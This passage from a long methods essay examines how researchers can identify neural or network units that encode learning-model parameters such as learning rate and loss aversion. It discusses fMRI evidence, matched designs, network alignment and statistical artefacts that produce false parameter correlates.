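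The second matched moment, the first outcome, gave a weaker result in the ventral striatum. Activity there was lower when the crabs appeared further from the cage, as expected of a reward signal. At low-noise locations, this relationship strengthened in the second half of the session (p = 0.027). An error signal scaled by α would change in this way, but Simoens and colleagues had not predicted the direction of the change.

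### A learning rate or a context

The increase over the session makes a simple response to position unlikely, but an increase would also occur if the region were responding to something else people learned about the locations, such as how widely the crabs scatter or how many they usually catch. Simoens and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that the region came to represent learning rates "(or the environment-specific statistics that drive them)".

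In the published reviews, one reviewer objected that the experiment cannot separate the effects of learning rate, task statistics and screen position. Simoens and colleagues replied that they do not consider the statistics a confound, because the statistics are meant to produce the different learning rates. This is a good answer about behaviour, since something has to make people learn at different speeds. It does not settle what the orbitofrontal cortex encodes, because a region that distinguished calm places from noisy ones would give the same result.

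Expected reward is another possible explanation. The design matches where people expect the first crabs to appear, but not how many they expect to catch during the visit. Based on the game's dimensions, a player who has found the centre would catch nearly twice as many crabs per drop at a low-noise location as at a high-noise one. Simoens and colleagues tried to control for this with a separate task meant to find regions that respond to expected reward. They found none, so they could not rule this explanation out.

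A region might also have a separate pattern for each location, unrelated to the others. The differences between such patterns would still correlate with the differences in learning rate (0.54), because the analysis included pairs of the same location from different parts of the session, for which the predicted difference in learning rate is zero. They would correlate even more strongly with distance (0.70), so if such patterns had become clearer over the session, the match with position should have risen too. It did not, which counts against this explanation.

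If the region sets the learning rate, its activity should predict behaviour. In response to another reviewer, Simoens and colleagues tested whether people whose central orbitofrontal activity distinguished the noise levels more clearly also changed their learning rates more. They found no significant correlation, but 49 people is a small sample for a test of individual differences. A more direct test would compare single visits to the same location. If the region encodes α, its activity on arrival should predict how far the player moves the cage after the first outcome. The noise level is the same on all these visits, so activity that encodes only the context could not predict the size of the movement.

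An agent might also need only a representation of context to change its learning rate. *Adaptive Learning through Temporal Dynamics of State Representation* (Razmi and Nassar, 2022) describes a network that maps an internal representation of context to a response. When this representation shifts, the network attaches new feedback to a different context, where older outcomes have less influence, so its behaviour looks like fast learning. In a matched design, activity in such a network could predict α very well, even though the network does not multiply its errors by a learning rate.

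### Choosing the contexts

The more contexts there are for each level of the parameter, the less likely a unit is to match the levels by chance. Suppose a unit responds arbitrarily to each context, regardless of α. If a researcher compares one high-α context with one low-α context, the unit will always appear to distinguish the two levels. With two contexts for each level, the chance that both high-α contexts give more activity than both low-α ones, or both give less, is one in three. With three it is 10%, and with five it is 0.8%. For six locations at three levels, as in the crab game, the chance that activity will rise or fall consistently with α is 2.2%. In a network of 1,000 such units, about 22 would do so by chance, so the researcher also has to correct for the number of units.

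Contexts that share a level of the parameter should have little else in common. If each noise level in the crab game had occupied two locations on opposite sides of the island, the distance between locations would have been uncorrelated with the difference in their learning rates. Players might have found this arrangement harder to learn.

The contexts should also reach the same α in different ways. Since volatility and noise have opposite effects on the best learning rate, a researcher can raise both and leave it unchanged. In the Kalman filter described earlier, the learning rate settles at a level that depends only on the ratio of the drift v to the noise σ²:

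| | σ² = 1 | σ² = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| v = 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| v = 1 | 0.62 | 0.27 |

A unit that encodes α should respond equally in the two conditions where the optimal learning rate is 0.27, although volatility and noise are both ten times higher in one than in the other. A volatility unit's response would differ between the rows, and a noise unit's response would differ between the columns. The researcher first has to check that the fitted α is similar in the two conditions, because people do not always learn at the optimal rate.

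The crab game lacks a comparison of this kind because the best learning rate always falls as the noise rises. A seventh location with a spread and noise of 6.25% each would provide one. Its best learning rate would be 0.5, the same as at the medium-noise locations, but its noise would match that of the low-noise locations. The first errors there would be smaller than elsewhere, so the comparison would be valid only on arrival, before the first outcome.

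A decoder is a program that predicts the level of α from activity. Testing it on contexts it was not trained on gives stronger evidence than testing it on new trials from familiar ones. The new contexts should resemble the old ones only in their level of α. For instance, a decoder trained on one low-noise and one high-noise location in the crab game might succeed on the other two just because they are nearby. It would be better to train it on contexts that differ in volatility and test it on contexts that differ in noise. Simoens and colleagues did not test new locations, but they suggest adding some late in the task to see whether people transfer a learning rate to them.

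The order of the contexts should vary, so that slow changes in activity over a session are not mistaken for an effect of α. Behrens and colleagues reversed the order of the blocks for half their participants. In the crab game, players visited all six locations in random order before returning to any, which spread each noise level evenly over the session.

Finally, the manipulation should change only the parameter of interest. In *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards*, volatility raised people's learning rates for both wins and losses but had no detectable effect on the inverse temperature β (F(1, 28) = 0.01, p = 0.92). If β had changed too, a unit whose activity differed between the conditions might have encoded how consistently people chose rather than the learning rate. A fitted β is an imperfect check, because simulations by Nassar and Gold showed that fitting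 a fixed learning rate α to a learner whose α varies also distorts the estimate of β.

### Replaying histories in a network

A researcher can match conditions much more closely in a trained network with frozen weights. For example, a recurrent network like the one Wang and colleagues trained receives its last action and last reward as input. The researcher runs it through many histories, or context prefixes, some stable and some volatile, and saves its activity at the end of each. In a language model, the prefix could be an instruction in the prompt.

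The researcher then runs the network from each saved state on the same short series of actions and rewards. The researcher writes the actions into the input, regardless of what the network would have chosen. Otherwise, a network that learns quickly would abandon a losing machine sooner than one that learns slowly, and would receive different rewards.

The values also have to match at the end of the prefix, but different histories usually leave the network with different values. The researcher can run thousands of prefixes and keep only those after which the network chooses each machine about half the time. This matches the difference between the two values but not their level, since both could be high or both low. The researcher can match the level using the network's estimate of future reward. They can also pair every prefix with a mirror image in which the two machines are swapped, so that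 a preference for one machine cancels out on average.

The researcher can measure α at this point by running the network twice from the same saved state, with the first forced choice winning in one run and winning nothing in the other. If the network behaves like a Rescorla-Wagner learner with a softmax, the value of the chosen machine differs by α between the runs, and the log-odds of choosing it again differ by βα. After another forced choice of the same machine, with the same outcome in both runs, the log-odds differ by βα(1 − α). Dividing the second log-odds difference by the first gives 1 − α. With β = 5, the two differences are 2.5 and 1.25 for α = 0.5, and 0.25 and 0.24 for α = 0.05. A prefix that doubled β would double both differences but leave their ratio unchanged, so the researcher can use the ratio to distinguish a change in learning rate from a change in consistency.

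The researcher then looks for parameter units by comparing activity across prefixes just before the first forced outcome, when V is equal but α differs. With hundreds of prefixes for each level of α, the researcher can include all four combinations of volatility and noise from the table above and keep some of them for testing. For the volatility units in Wang and colleagues' network, this would include the test with noisier outcomes described earlier, though the network would first need training on tasks that vary in both noise and volatility. The prefixes could also end with the same ten trials, so that the most recent outcomes would be the same for stable and volatile histories.

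Comparisons after the first update still need a correction for V and δ. The effect of the prefix may also fade as the replayed outcomes give the network new evidence about how volatile the task is. If the network would almost never choose the forced actions, its activity may be unlike any that occurs when it chooses for itself. The researcher can reduce this problem by using only action sequences that are reasonably likely after every prefix.

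## Comparing agents that differ in the parameter

Researchers cannot easily give one person several degrees of loss aversion, but people already differ in it. Loss aversion is a greater sensitivity to losses than to gains of the same size. In a simple model, an even chance of gaining G or losing L has the value

V = G − λL

where λ is the loss-aversion parameter (unrelated to the earlier quantities with this symbol). A person with λ = 2 accepts a gamble only if the possible gain is more than twice the possible loss. If a unit in person i codes this value, its activity is

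y_i(t) = b_i + φ_i × (G(t) − λ_i L(t))

Studies often combine three analyses of how λ relates to activity, although each concerns a different term of this equation:

| Comparison across people | Term | What a correlation could show |
|---|---|---|
| λ with mean activity | b | The unit's level of activity differs between more and less loss-averse people |
| λ with the coupling coefficient | φ | Value signals are stronger or weaker in loss-averse people |
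| λ from choices with λ from activity | λ | The unit weighs losses against gains as the person's choices do |

### What each comparison could show

Only a correlation between λ and mean activity could point to a parameter unit, since such a unit should have a different activity level in each person. But a unit that codes only value can produce the same correlation, because the average of G − λL also falls as λ rises. Canessa and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem by scanning 57 people at rest, with no gambles on the screen. Loss aversion correlated with the strength of activity in the left ventral striatum and the right posterior insula. The value of an offer cannot explain this, though loss-averse people may also differ in mood or alertness in the scanner.

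The correlate can also be a feature of brain structure rather than activity. Canessa, Crespi and colleagues (2013), in *The Functional and Structural Neural Basis of Individual Differences in Loss Aversion*, related loss aversion to grey matter volume in a network that includes the amygdala and the striatum. Arioli and colleagues (2025) related loss aversion to the structure of white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, in 130 people.

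A correlation between the parameter and φ would suggest that the strength of the value signal depends on the parameter. *Mesolimbic dopamine D2 receptors and neural representations of subjective value* tested this with the discount rate κ and found no significant correlation in any of four regions. The strongest was −0.31, in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, with a 95% interval from −0.65 to 0.13, so the study could have missed a sizeable effect. Even a true correlation of zero would not be evidence against value coding, because a patient person and an impatient person can discount rewards differently and still have equally strong value signals. A significant correlation would also be ambiguous, because φ depends on each person's blood-flow response and on how the researcher scales the regressor.

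Estimating the parameter a second time, from the unit's activity, avoids much of this difficulty. The activity rises by φ for each dollar of possible gain and falls by φλ for each dollar of possible loss. Dividing the fall by the rise gives λ, whatever the values of b and φ.

### Two matches between brain and behaviour

Tom, Fox and colleagues (2007), in *The Neural Basis of Loss Aversion in Decision-Making Under Risk*, scanned 16 people while they accepted or rejected gambles with possible gains of $10 to $40 and possible losses of $5 to $20. The researchers varied gains and losses independently and revealed no outcomes during the scan, so there were no prediction errors from wins and losses. The median loss-aversion parameter λ, estimated from people's choices, was 1.93 (range 0.99 to 6.75).

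Activity in the striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with possible gains and fell with possible losses. In the striatum, the slope was steeper for losses than for gains in 14 of the 16 people. Tom and colleagues then searched the whole brain for places where the difference between the two slopes, which they call neural loss aversion, correlated with λ. They found several, including the ventral striatum on both sides, where the relationship remained significant without the most extreme participant (P = 0.004).

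In the equation above, the difference between slopes equals φλ − φ, or φ(λ − 1). It therefore depends on the strength of the signal, φ, as well as on λ, and is not quite a second estimate of λ. Someone with φ = 1 and λ = 3 has the same neural loss aversion as someone with φ = 2 and λ = 2. This may matter here, because more loss-averse people also had steeper responses to gains in the sensorimotor and superior frontal cortex. If φ were unrelated to λ, the slope for gains would not change with λ. The ratio of the slopes equals λ, but it becomes very unstable when the slope for gains is close to zero, which is a good reason to prefer the difference.

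Selecting voxels by their correlation with the parameter also inflates the correlation found in them. The correlation in a voxel must be at least 0.74 to reach p < 0.001 with 16 people, or 0.43 with 56 people. Voxels that pass this threshold in the smaller sample will therefore show a strong correlation even if the true one is modest.

Kable and Glimcher (2007), in *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice*, estimated the discount rate from both choices and neural activity. Participants chose between $20 now and a larger sum, up to $110, after a delay of six hours to 180 days. Twelve people completed three preliminary sessions, and the researchers scanned the ten with stable discount rates. Their rates ranged from 0.0005 to 0.1189 per day. The most patient person preferred $21 in a month to $20 now, and the least patient preferred $20 now to $68 in a month.

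Activity in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex followed each person's own subjective value. Kable and Glimcher then refitted the regression with κ free to vary to estimate a neural discount rate for each region. On logarithmic scales, the slope between neural and behavioural rates would be 1 if they matched perfectly and 0 if a region had the same discount rate in everyone. The slope across all three regions was 0.69 (standard error 0.16), and the typical difference between the two rates was close to zero.

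The researchers had selected those regions because their activity followed subjective value calculated with the behavioural κ, which favoured a match between the neural and behavioural rates. Kable and Glimcher therefore repeated the analysis in voxels chosen without using κ. The pooled slope was almost the same, 0.70, but its standard error doubled to 0.31 (P = 0.03), and the slope was not significant in any single region. Pooling also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, since the 24 points in this analysis came from only ten people. In one person with a behavioural rate of 0.0042, the neural rates in the three regions were 0.0052, 0.0010 and 0.0099.

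### Later tests of the loss-aversion result

Canessa, Crespi and colleagues used the same measure of neural loss aversion with 56 people and 104 gambles. They too found that the striatum's response reflected loss aversion, but activity in the amygdala and posterior insula also rose with possible losses. Tom and colleagues had found no region where this happened. Botvinik-Nezer, Iwanir and colleagues (2019), in *fMRI data of mixed gambles from the Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study*, suggest that the results may differ because Tom and colleagues had a small sample and used a range of possible gains twice as large as the range of possible losses, whereas Canessa, Crespi and colleagues used equal ranges.

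To help settle the question, researchers scanned 108 people, half with each kind of range, and 70 teams analysed the data independently. *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020) reports that 84% of teams found that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex fell with possible losses in the group with larger gains. Only 21% to 37% found each of five other predicted effects of gains or losses in that region and the ventral striatum, and about 6% found each predicted effect in the amygdala. However, all nine hypotheses concerned average responses in a group, and the project did not ask the teams to test whether neural and behavioural loss aversion are correlated across people.

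One of the teams, Bobadilla-Suarez, Guest and Love (2020), looked at individual differences. *Subjective value and decision entropy are jointly encoded by aligned gradients across the human brain* reports that λ tracked the ratio of voxels whose activity fell with value to voxels whose activity rose with it. This supports a link between loss aversion and the brain's response to value, but a ratio of voxel counts is not an estimate of λ. The slopes also depend on what else is in the regression. In *Model-based fMRI giveth and taketh away*, the team explains that two of its positive effects of gain disappeared when it added a measure of how certain each choice was.

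### Why a match does not reveal a parameter unit

Suppose one region calculates V = G − λL and sends the result to another, which copies it. The slopes of the second region's activity against gains and losses give the right λ for every person, although that region never weighs a gain against a loss. The same is true of any region whose activity depends on the offer only through V. If activity is f(V), the chain rule gives a slope of f′(V) for gains and −λf′(V) for losses, so the ratio of their magnitudes is still λ. A region that prepares the response "accept" could therefore match behaviour as well as one that codes value.

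By contrast, a unit that encoded only the parameter would stay at one level of activity as gains and losses changed, so its slopes for gains and losses would both be zero and their ratio undefined. Researchers who estimate λ or κ from voxels that respond to value have already excluded any such unit.

Kable and Glimcher's result still supports a signal for value discounted at each person's own rate. It counts against a signal for the amount of money alone or the delay alone, and against one that uses the same discount rate for everyone.

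A researcher comparing people to find a parameter unit could use offers whose value does not depend on the parameter. If L is zero, V equals G whatever λ is, and if a reward is immediate, its value does not depend on κ. A unit whose activity still differed between more and less loss-averse people when L was zero would be a better candidate, provided its baseline did not differ for some other reason.

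### Unit 17 in another network

A small example shows why the hidden units of two independently trained networks do not correspond. Take a network with inputs G and L and two hidden units that pass on positive inputs unchanged:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1: weights from G and L | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Unit 1: weight to output | 1 | −2 |
| Unit 2: weights from G and L | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
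| Unit 2: weight to output | −2 | 1 |
| Activity of units 1 and 2 when G = 30, L = 10 | 30, 10 | 10, 30 |
| Output | 10 | 10 |

Network B is network A with its hidden units swapped, together with their weights. Both networks calculate G − 2L for every offer, so they can't be told apart by their choices. But unit 1 responds to gains in A and to losses in B. This freedom to reorder units is called permutation symmetry, and the random starting weights largely determine which order a network learns. A network with 48 hidden units has 48!, or about 10⁶¹, equivalent orders. If a researcher trains 20 networks and correlates λ with the activity of "unit 17", the analysis compares 20 unrelated units.

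In networks like A and B, the scale of each unit is arbitrary too. Doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weight out of it leaves the output unchanged but doubles the unit's coupling coefficient. Comparing φ between networks therefore means little even when the researcher has matched their units correctly.

One remedy is to use a summary that ignores which unit is which, such as the proportion of units that respond to losses, or the distances between activity patterns on different trials. For the offers (30, 10) and (20, 20), the distance between patterns is 14.1 in both A and B. Such distances can also be compared between networks and brains. *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts* (Brochard and Daunizeau, 2024) fitted a network to each participant's choices in the 108-person dataset and compared its distances with those in the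 participant's orbitofrontal cortex. The match was closest in one lateral part of this region. Networks with and without a mechanism for adapting to the range of offers matched equally well, but only the adaptive ones correctly predicted how choices differed between the two groups.

A more basic drawback of distances in a search for parameters is that a unit with the same activity in every pattern doesn't affect them. Suppose network A had a third unit whose activity was always 2, the network's value of λ. The patterns would become (30, 10, 2) and (20, 20, 2), and the distance between them would still be 14.1.

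Alternatively, the researcher can align the networks by giving them the same inputs and matching units whose activity varies together. If gains and losses vary independently, unit 1 of A correlates perfectly with unit 2 of B and not at all with unit 1 of B, which reveals the swap. More flexible methods rotate one network's whole activity space onto the other's. These can match networks that divide the same information differently among their units, but they match directions in activity space rather than single units. A very flexible alignment may also remove the difference the researcher is looking for. A unit that encodes a fixed parameter is again a problem, because it has no variation within a network to match on.

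Fine-tuning several variants from one base model largely avoids the need for alignment, since units tend to keep their roles if training changes the weights only a little. The researcher still has to check that they did, because in Xu and colleagues' comparison of value neurons in Qwen models, the overlap was far above chance but below half. The variants also share whatever solution the base model learned, so ten variants of one model provide much less evidence about networks in general than ten networks trained from different starting weights.

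The remaining option is to train one network to behave with different values of λ, giving it the desired value as an input. The researcher can then vary λ at will and compare the same units across its values. But because the input encodes λ, some unit probably will too. Finding such a unit shows how this network uses an instruction, but doesn't show how a network with a single fixed λ works. *Training of loss aversion modulates neural sensitivity toward potential gains* did something roughly similar in humans, using contexts and feedback to encourage more or less loss-averse choices. The training mainly changed sensitivity to gains, both in behaviour and in the brain.

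### Whatever made the agents different

Whatever makes agents differ in a parameter may also affect their activity in other ways. Brochard and Daunizeau found that the range of offers alone changed loss aversion. The average λ was about 1.5 in people who saw gains up to twice the largest loss, and about 1.04 in people who saw equal ranges of gains and losses. In the first 16 trials it was about 1.3 in both groups, so the difference probably arose during the experiment, although the change over time did not differ significantly between groups. *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse* reports loss aversion, no loss aversion and the reverse of loss aversion when only the ranges were changed.

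This complicates analyses that combine the two groups, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues did. Given the size of the group difference, a region whose activity depended only on the range of offers would correlate with λ at about 0.3 across all 104 participants, which would be highly significant. Testing the correlation separately within each group would remove the problem.

Kable and Glimcher's study may have a similar weakness, because it tailored the delayed amounts to each person. Impatient people need larger amounts to make waiting attractive, so the amounts they were offered may also have varied more widely. If a brain region responds less to each extra dollar when amounts vary widely, delay will seem to matter more relative to money in impatient people, as it would if the region discounted more steeply. *Activity in dlPFC and its effective connectivity to vmPFC are associated with temporal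 discounting* gave all 27 participants the same options, so differences in the offers could not explain differences in activity between participants.

With networks, the researcher can control the causes of differences in α more directly. If every fast learner was trained on a volatile task and every slow learner on a stable one, any effect of the training task on activity will look like a correlate of α. By training many networks on each task with different random seeds, the researcher can test whether activity varies with α among networks with the same training. A poorly trained network may combine an unusual α with noisy choices and weak value signals, so the comparison should include only networks that perform about equally well, and all of them should receive the same test inputs.

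### Unreliable estimates

Errors in the parameter weaken its correlation with activity. If the errors are independent, the expected correlation is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of parameter × reliability of neural measure)

Reliability is the share of the variation between agents that reflects real differences, and it can be estimated by measuring the same agents twice. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5 and the estimate from choices has a reliability of 0.7. Suppose also that the neural estimate has a reliability of 0.17, the agreement between repeated runs in the simulations of α described earlier. The expected correlation between the two estimates is then only 0.17. Detecting it with 80% power takes about 260 people, compared with 29 if both measures were perfectly reliable.

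A reliable estimate may still be specific to one task. Tisdall, Frey and colleagues (2020) argue that studies of brain activity and risk taking give mixed results partly because different measures of risk taking agree poorly. If two tasks rank people differently, we should not expect a region whose activity correlates with the parameter from one task to correlate with the parameter from the other.

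Researchers can run a trained network for as many trials as they need to estimate α or λ almost exactly, so unreliable parameter estimates are much less of a problem than with people.

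## False parameter units caused by variables whose statistics depend on the parameter

The learning rate, α, affects how much value (V) and prediction error (δ) vary over a session. A unit that encodes only V or δ can therefore behave differently in fast and slow learners, and a researcher who compares the two groups may mistake it for a parameter unit.

### How α changes the spread of V and δ

Suppose outcomes are independent from trial to trial, with mean m and variance s². The learning rule then amounts to

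V(t+1) = (1 − α)V(t) + αr(t)

V(t) depends only on outcomes before trial t, so it is independent of r(t) and the variances of the two terms add. After many trials the variance of V stops changing, which means that

Var(V) = (1 − α)²Var(V) + α²s²

Solving for Var(V) gives the formula used earlier:

Var(V) = αs² / (2 − α)

The prediction error, r − V, is also the difference of two independent terms, so

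Var(δ) = s² + Var(V) = 2s² / (2 − α)

Finally, V(t+1) keeps a share 1 − α of V(t) and adds something unrelated to it. The correlation between neighbouring values is therefore 1 − α, and between values k trials apart it is (1 − α)^k. For the slow and fast learners from earlier sections:

| | α = 0.05 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of V | m | m |
| Var(V) | 0.026s² | 0.333s² |
| Mean of δ | 0 | 0 |
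| Var(δ) | 1.026s² | 1.333s² |
| Correlation of V with V one trial later | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Correlation of V with V five trials later | 0.77 | 0.03 |

The variance of V is 13 times as large in the fast learner, but the variance of δ is only 30% larger, because most of the variance of δ comes from the outcomes.

These results hold only for long sessions. Wilson and Niv, who derived more general versions, urge caution when both the number of trials and the learning rate are small. For example, if both learners start with a value of 0.5 and a machine pays out 80% of the time, the slow learner's value averages about 0.69 over the first 50 trials and the fast learner's about 0.79. The means differ because the slow learner's value takes longer to rise from 0.5 towards 0.8.

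The results also change if payoffs drift. With settings close to those of Wilson and Niv's second dataset, their formulas give a variance of δ about 2.4 times as large for the slow learner as for the fast one, because the slow learner's estimates lag behind the payoffs. A false correlate of α can therefore have either sign, depending on the task.

### From the spread of a variable to the mean of a unit

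A unit with activity b + φV has a long-run mean of b + φm, which does not depend on α. The mean of a unit that is linear in δ does not depend on α either. But neurons can't fire fewer than zero spikes, and most hidden units in artificial networks apply a nonlinear function to their input. The mean activity of such units depends on how widely their input varies as well as on its average.

Suppose a machine pays out half the time, so that m = 0.5 and s² = 0.25, and a neuron fires 40V² spikes. The average of V² is m² + Var(V), so the neuron averages 10.3 spikes in the slow learner and 13.3 in the fast one, even though it responds to any given value in the same way in both. A researcher who compared only the averages would see a neuron whose activity rises with the learning rate.

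A threshold can have a much larger effect. A neuron might be silent until V passes 0.7 and then fire 100 × (V − 0.7) spikes. In the fast learner, V is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so it passes the threshold on 30% of trials and the neuron averages 4.5 spikes per trial. In the slow learner, V has a standard deviation of only 0.08 and passes 0.7 on fewer than 1% of trials, so the neuron averages less than 0.1 spikes per trial. The neuron therefore appears to signal fast learning, although its firing depends only on V.

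Not every threshold has this effect. If outcomes are either 1 or 0, a neuron that signals only positive prediction errors fires in proportion to 1 − V after a win and not at all after a loss, so its average firing is proportional to m(1 − m) whatever α is. But if outcomes are normally distributed, the average positive error is proportional to the standard deviation of δ, which is 14% higher in the fast learner.

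Dopamine neurons show that researchers can be misled in this way. Niv and colleagues note that these neurons raise their firing by about 270% for positive errors but lower it by only about 55% for negative ones. In their model, which shrinks negative errors to a sixth of their size, the average response when a reward is due is

p(1 − p) × (1 − 1/6)

where p is the probability of reward. This is largest at p = 0.5, where the outcome is most uncertain, so a neuron that signals only prediction error appears to encode uncertainty. Unlike the ramp described earlier, the response at this moment doesn't depend on α.

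When agents choose for themselves, even a linear unit's mean firing can differ between agents with different parameters. With the two machines from the first section, whose values are 0.7 and 0.5, an agent with an inverse temperature (β) of 1 picks the better one 55% of the time, so the average value of its choices is 0.61. With β = 10, the average is 0.68. A neuron that fires 10 extra spikes per unit of chosen value would average about 0.7 more spikes in the second agent and could be mistaken for a unit that encodes β. The learning rate can have the same effect, because an agent that adapts to a changing task at the right speed earns more reward.

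### Dividing a regressor by its standard deviation

Many studies compare agents by the coupling coefficient φ instead of mean activity. If each agent's V and δ come from its own fitted α, and the model is right, the regression recovers φ correctly for fast and slow learners alike. But researchers often standardise a regressor first, dividing it by its standard deviation (SD) so that all regressors are on the same scale. The regression then becomes

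y(t) = b + (φ × SD) × (δ(t) / SD) + ε(t)

and the coefficient it returns is φ × SD instead of φ. Two agents with the same φ will have coefficients that differ by 14% for δ and by a factor of 3.6 for V (the square roots of 1.3 and 13) if their learning rates are 0.05 and 0.5.

*Assessing inter-individual differences with task-related functional neuroimaging* (Lebreton and colleagues, 2019) describes such differences as spurious, since they come from the spread of the regressor and not from the brain's response. *Interpretation of individual differences in computational neuroscience using a latent input approach* (Schaaf, Miletić and colleagues, 2025) adds that a brain could hardly respond to errors standardised in this way, because nobody knows the standard deviation until the experiment is over. It recommends leaving the regressors unstandardised and reporting that choice. Few of the developmental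 studies it reviewed (at least 12) reported whether they had standardised, so it is difficult to tell how many results this affects.

Using unstandardised regressors does not always prevent false parameter effects. A neuron might adjust its sensitivity according to the range of recent errors, which would not require information from the whole session. If it adjusted fully, its response to an error of a given size would be weaker in the fast learner, and an unstandardised regression would show a difference in φ caused by this adjustment. The researcher can test for the adjustment by varying the range of outcomes while α stays the same.

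Even with unstandardised regressors, the estimate of φ is less precise for the slow learner, whose values hardly vary. Suppose φ = 10 for value, the noise is 4 spikes, the session has 200 trials and the machine pays out half the time. The standard error of φ is then about 1.0 in the fast learner and 3.5 in the slow one. At a threshold of p < 0.001, the researcher would detect nearly every such neuron in the fast learner but only about 30% of them in the slow one. Counting significant neurons would suggest that fast learners have three times as many value neurons. Standardising doesn't help here, because it changes a coefficient and its standard error by the same factor.

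### One learning rate for everyone

Researchers often use a single α for all participants because individual estimates are noisy. Wilson and Niv's finding that a wrong α rarely hides a signal seems to support this practice, but they mainly asked whether a signal is present in an individual or a group. Katahira and Toyama (2021), in *Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI*, asked what happens when researchers compare signal size between groups.

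If the true learning rate is α and the researcher assumes α̂, the expected coefficient is φ times the covariance of the true and assumed regressors, divided by the variance of the assumed one. For independent outcomes this gives

expected coefficient for δ = φ × (2 − α̂)(α + α̂) / [2(α + α̂ − αα̂)]

expected coefficient for V = φ × α(2 − α̂) / (α + α̂ − αα̂)

Both equal φ when α̂ = α. When α̂ lies between the learning rates of two groups, the coefficient is too low for the slower group and too high for the faster one. The table shows the result for the slow and fast learners if φ = 1 and s² = 1 in both:

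| Analysis | δ, slow | δ, fast | V, slow | V, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own α, not standardised | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Own α, standardised | 1.01 | 1.15 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| α̂ = 0.275 for both, not standardised | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.28 | 1.35 |

Standardising would not change the comparison in the last row. If both learners receive the same outcomes, a shared α̂ gives them the same regressor, so standardising multiplies both coefficients by the same number.

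Katahira and Toyama simulated 20 patients with α = 0.2 and 20 controls with α = 0.4, all with φ = 1, and analysed everyone with α̂ = 0.3. Each simulated person passively received 40 rewards in 100 trials. The patients' response to prediction errors appeared significantly weaker (p = 0.039, with a difference of 0.68 standard deviations), although the simulation gave them the same response as controls. When the regression had separate terms for reward and value, the false difference in the value term was 1.96 standard deviations. There was no significant difference in the reward term, which doesn't depend on α.

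The usual check for a prediction-error unit is to enter r and V as separate regressors. Here, that makes the false group difference larger, because the reward, which is the same for everyone, no longer reduces the effect of the error in V. According to Katahira and Toyama's formulas, a study of this size would find a false difference about half the time with δ as the only regressor and 99.9% of the time with r and V entered separately.

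Collecting more trials makes a false positive more likely, because the bias stays the same while the noise shrinks. Finding no significant difference between the groups in fitted α does not rule one out. When people within a group vary widely, the false difference in φ can be about as large, in standard deviations, as the true difference in α, and fitting errors make the difference in α harder to detect.

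The problem can also arise without distinct groups. In a simulation of 200 people, those with higher symptom scores had lower learning rates, and using α̂ = 0.4 for everyone produced a significant negative correlation between symptom score and the response to prediction errors. A researcher who correlated φ with fitted α in the same data would probably find a positive correlation and might conclude that the region's sensitivity sets the learning rate.

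Fitting α to each person does not help if the model omits something else that differs between people. Katahira and Toyama simulated 60 learners who partly forgot the value of the option they did not choose. This value shrank by 40% per trial in one group and by 5% in the other. When they fitted a model without forgetting, the response to prediction errors appeared 1.04 standard deviations weaker in the group that forgot faster, and the value term differed between the groups by 1.85 standard deviations. Both differences disappeared when the model included forgetting.

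These results are especially relevant to depression research, where some studies have found weaker responses to prediction errors in patients and others have not. Katahira and Toyama suggest that a shared learning rate or unmodelled forgetting could explain the disagreement, but they also cite a study by Kumar and colleagues as evidence against the first explanation. That study found a weaker response to reward prediction errors in unmedicated patients, and the difference was just as large with individual learning rates, although a difference in the response to punishment did shrink. The simulations therefore show that false differences of this kind are easy to produce, but not that the published differences arose this way.

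### Seven reasons for a difference in φ, or its absence

Schaaf and colleagues worked through seven situations in which people differ, mostly by simulation:

| What differs between people | Effect on the estimated φ |
|---|---|
| Learning rate, with each person's own δ as regressor | None, although the neural signal varies more in fast learners |
| Learning rate, with standardised δ | False difference |
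| φ itself | True difference |
| How long the neural response lasts | False difference |
| Inverse temperature β | None |
| Sensitivity to outcomes, which the model assumes is equal | False difference |
| Learning rate or type of model, which the analysis assumes is shared | False difference |

The first row shows that a difference in behaviour need not appear as a difference in φ. In the simulation, a fast and a slow learner had the same φ but visibly different neural signals, entirely because their δ differed. Finding no difference in φ therefore does not mean that the brains responded identically.

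Even a true difference in φ may be weak evidence of how strongly a person's brain encodes δ, since the signal may be in another region. Response duration is a problem mainly for fMRI, where doubling the duration of a brief response looks almost the same as doubling its strength. Researchers can allow for duration when they can observe it, for instance through reaction times, but the duration of a prediction-error response is hard to observe.

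For the last row, Schaaf and colleagues gave the two learners the same φ but calculated δ with the higher learning rate for both, and again found a false difference. They found another when one learner's α declined during the session but the analysis treated it as constant, which made the estimate of φ too low.

Sensitivity to outcomes is the hardest of these problems, because researchers can't infer it from behaviour. Let γ stand for this sensitivity (the reinforcer efficacy discussed earlier), so that δ = γr − V. If every value starts at zero, a person with γ = 4 has values and prediction errors four times as large as someone with γ = 1. Softmax depends only on β times the difference in value, so γ = 4 with β = 1 produces the same choice probabilities as γ = 1 with β = 4. If the true parameters are γ = 4 and β = 1, a researcher who assumes γ = 1 will estimate β as 4. The calculated prediction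 errors will be four times too small, so the estimate of φ will be four times too large.

The mistake can therefore create a false correlate of β. In a simulation by Schaaf and colleagues, β and φ were 1 in every dataset and only γ varied, from about 1 to 10. The estimates of both β and φ rose with γ. Across such people, β and φ would be almost perfectly correlated, and a region that encodes prediction error would look as if it controlled how consistently people choose. True differences in β had no such effect. (This applies to φ. As the example of the two machines showed, β can still change a unit's mean activity.)

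Katahira and Toyama interpret the same situation differently. Since neural data can't distinguish a larger γ from a larger φ, they suggest that the difference is better regarded as a true difference in the brain's response to prediction errors. Both readings are reasonable, because the region does respond more to each dollar, but the amplification may happen before the prediction error is calculated, in which case the region only passes it on.

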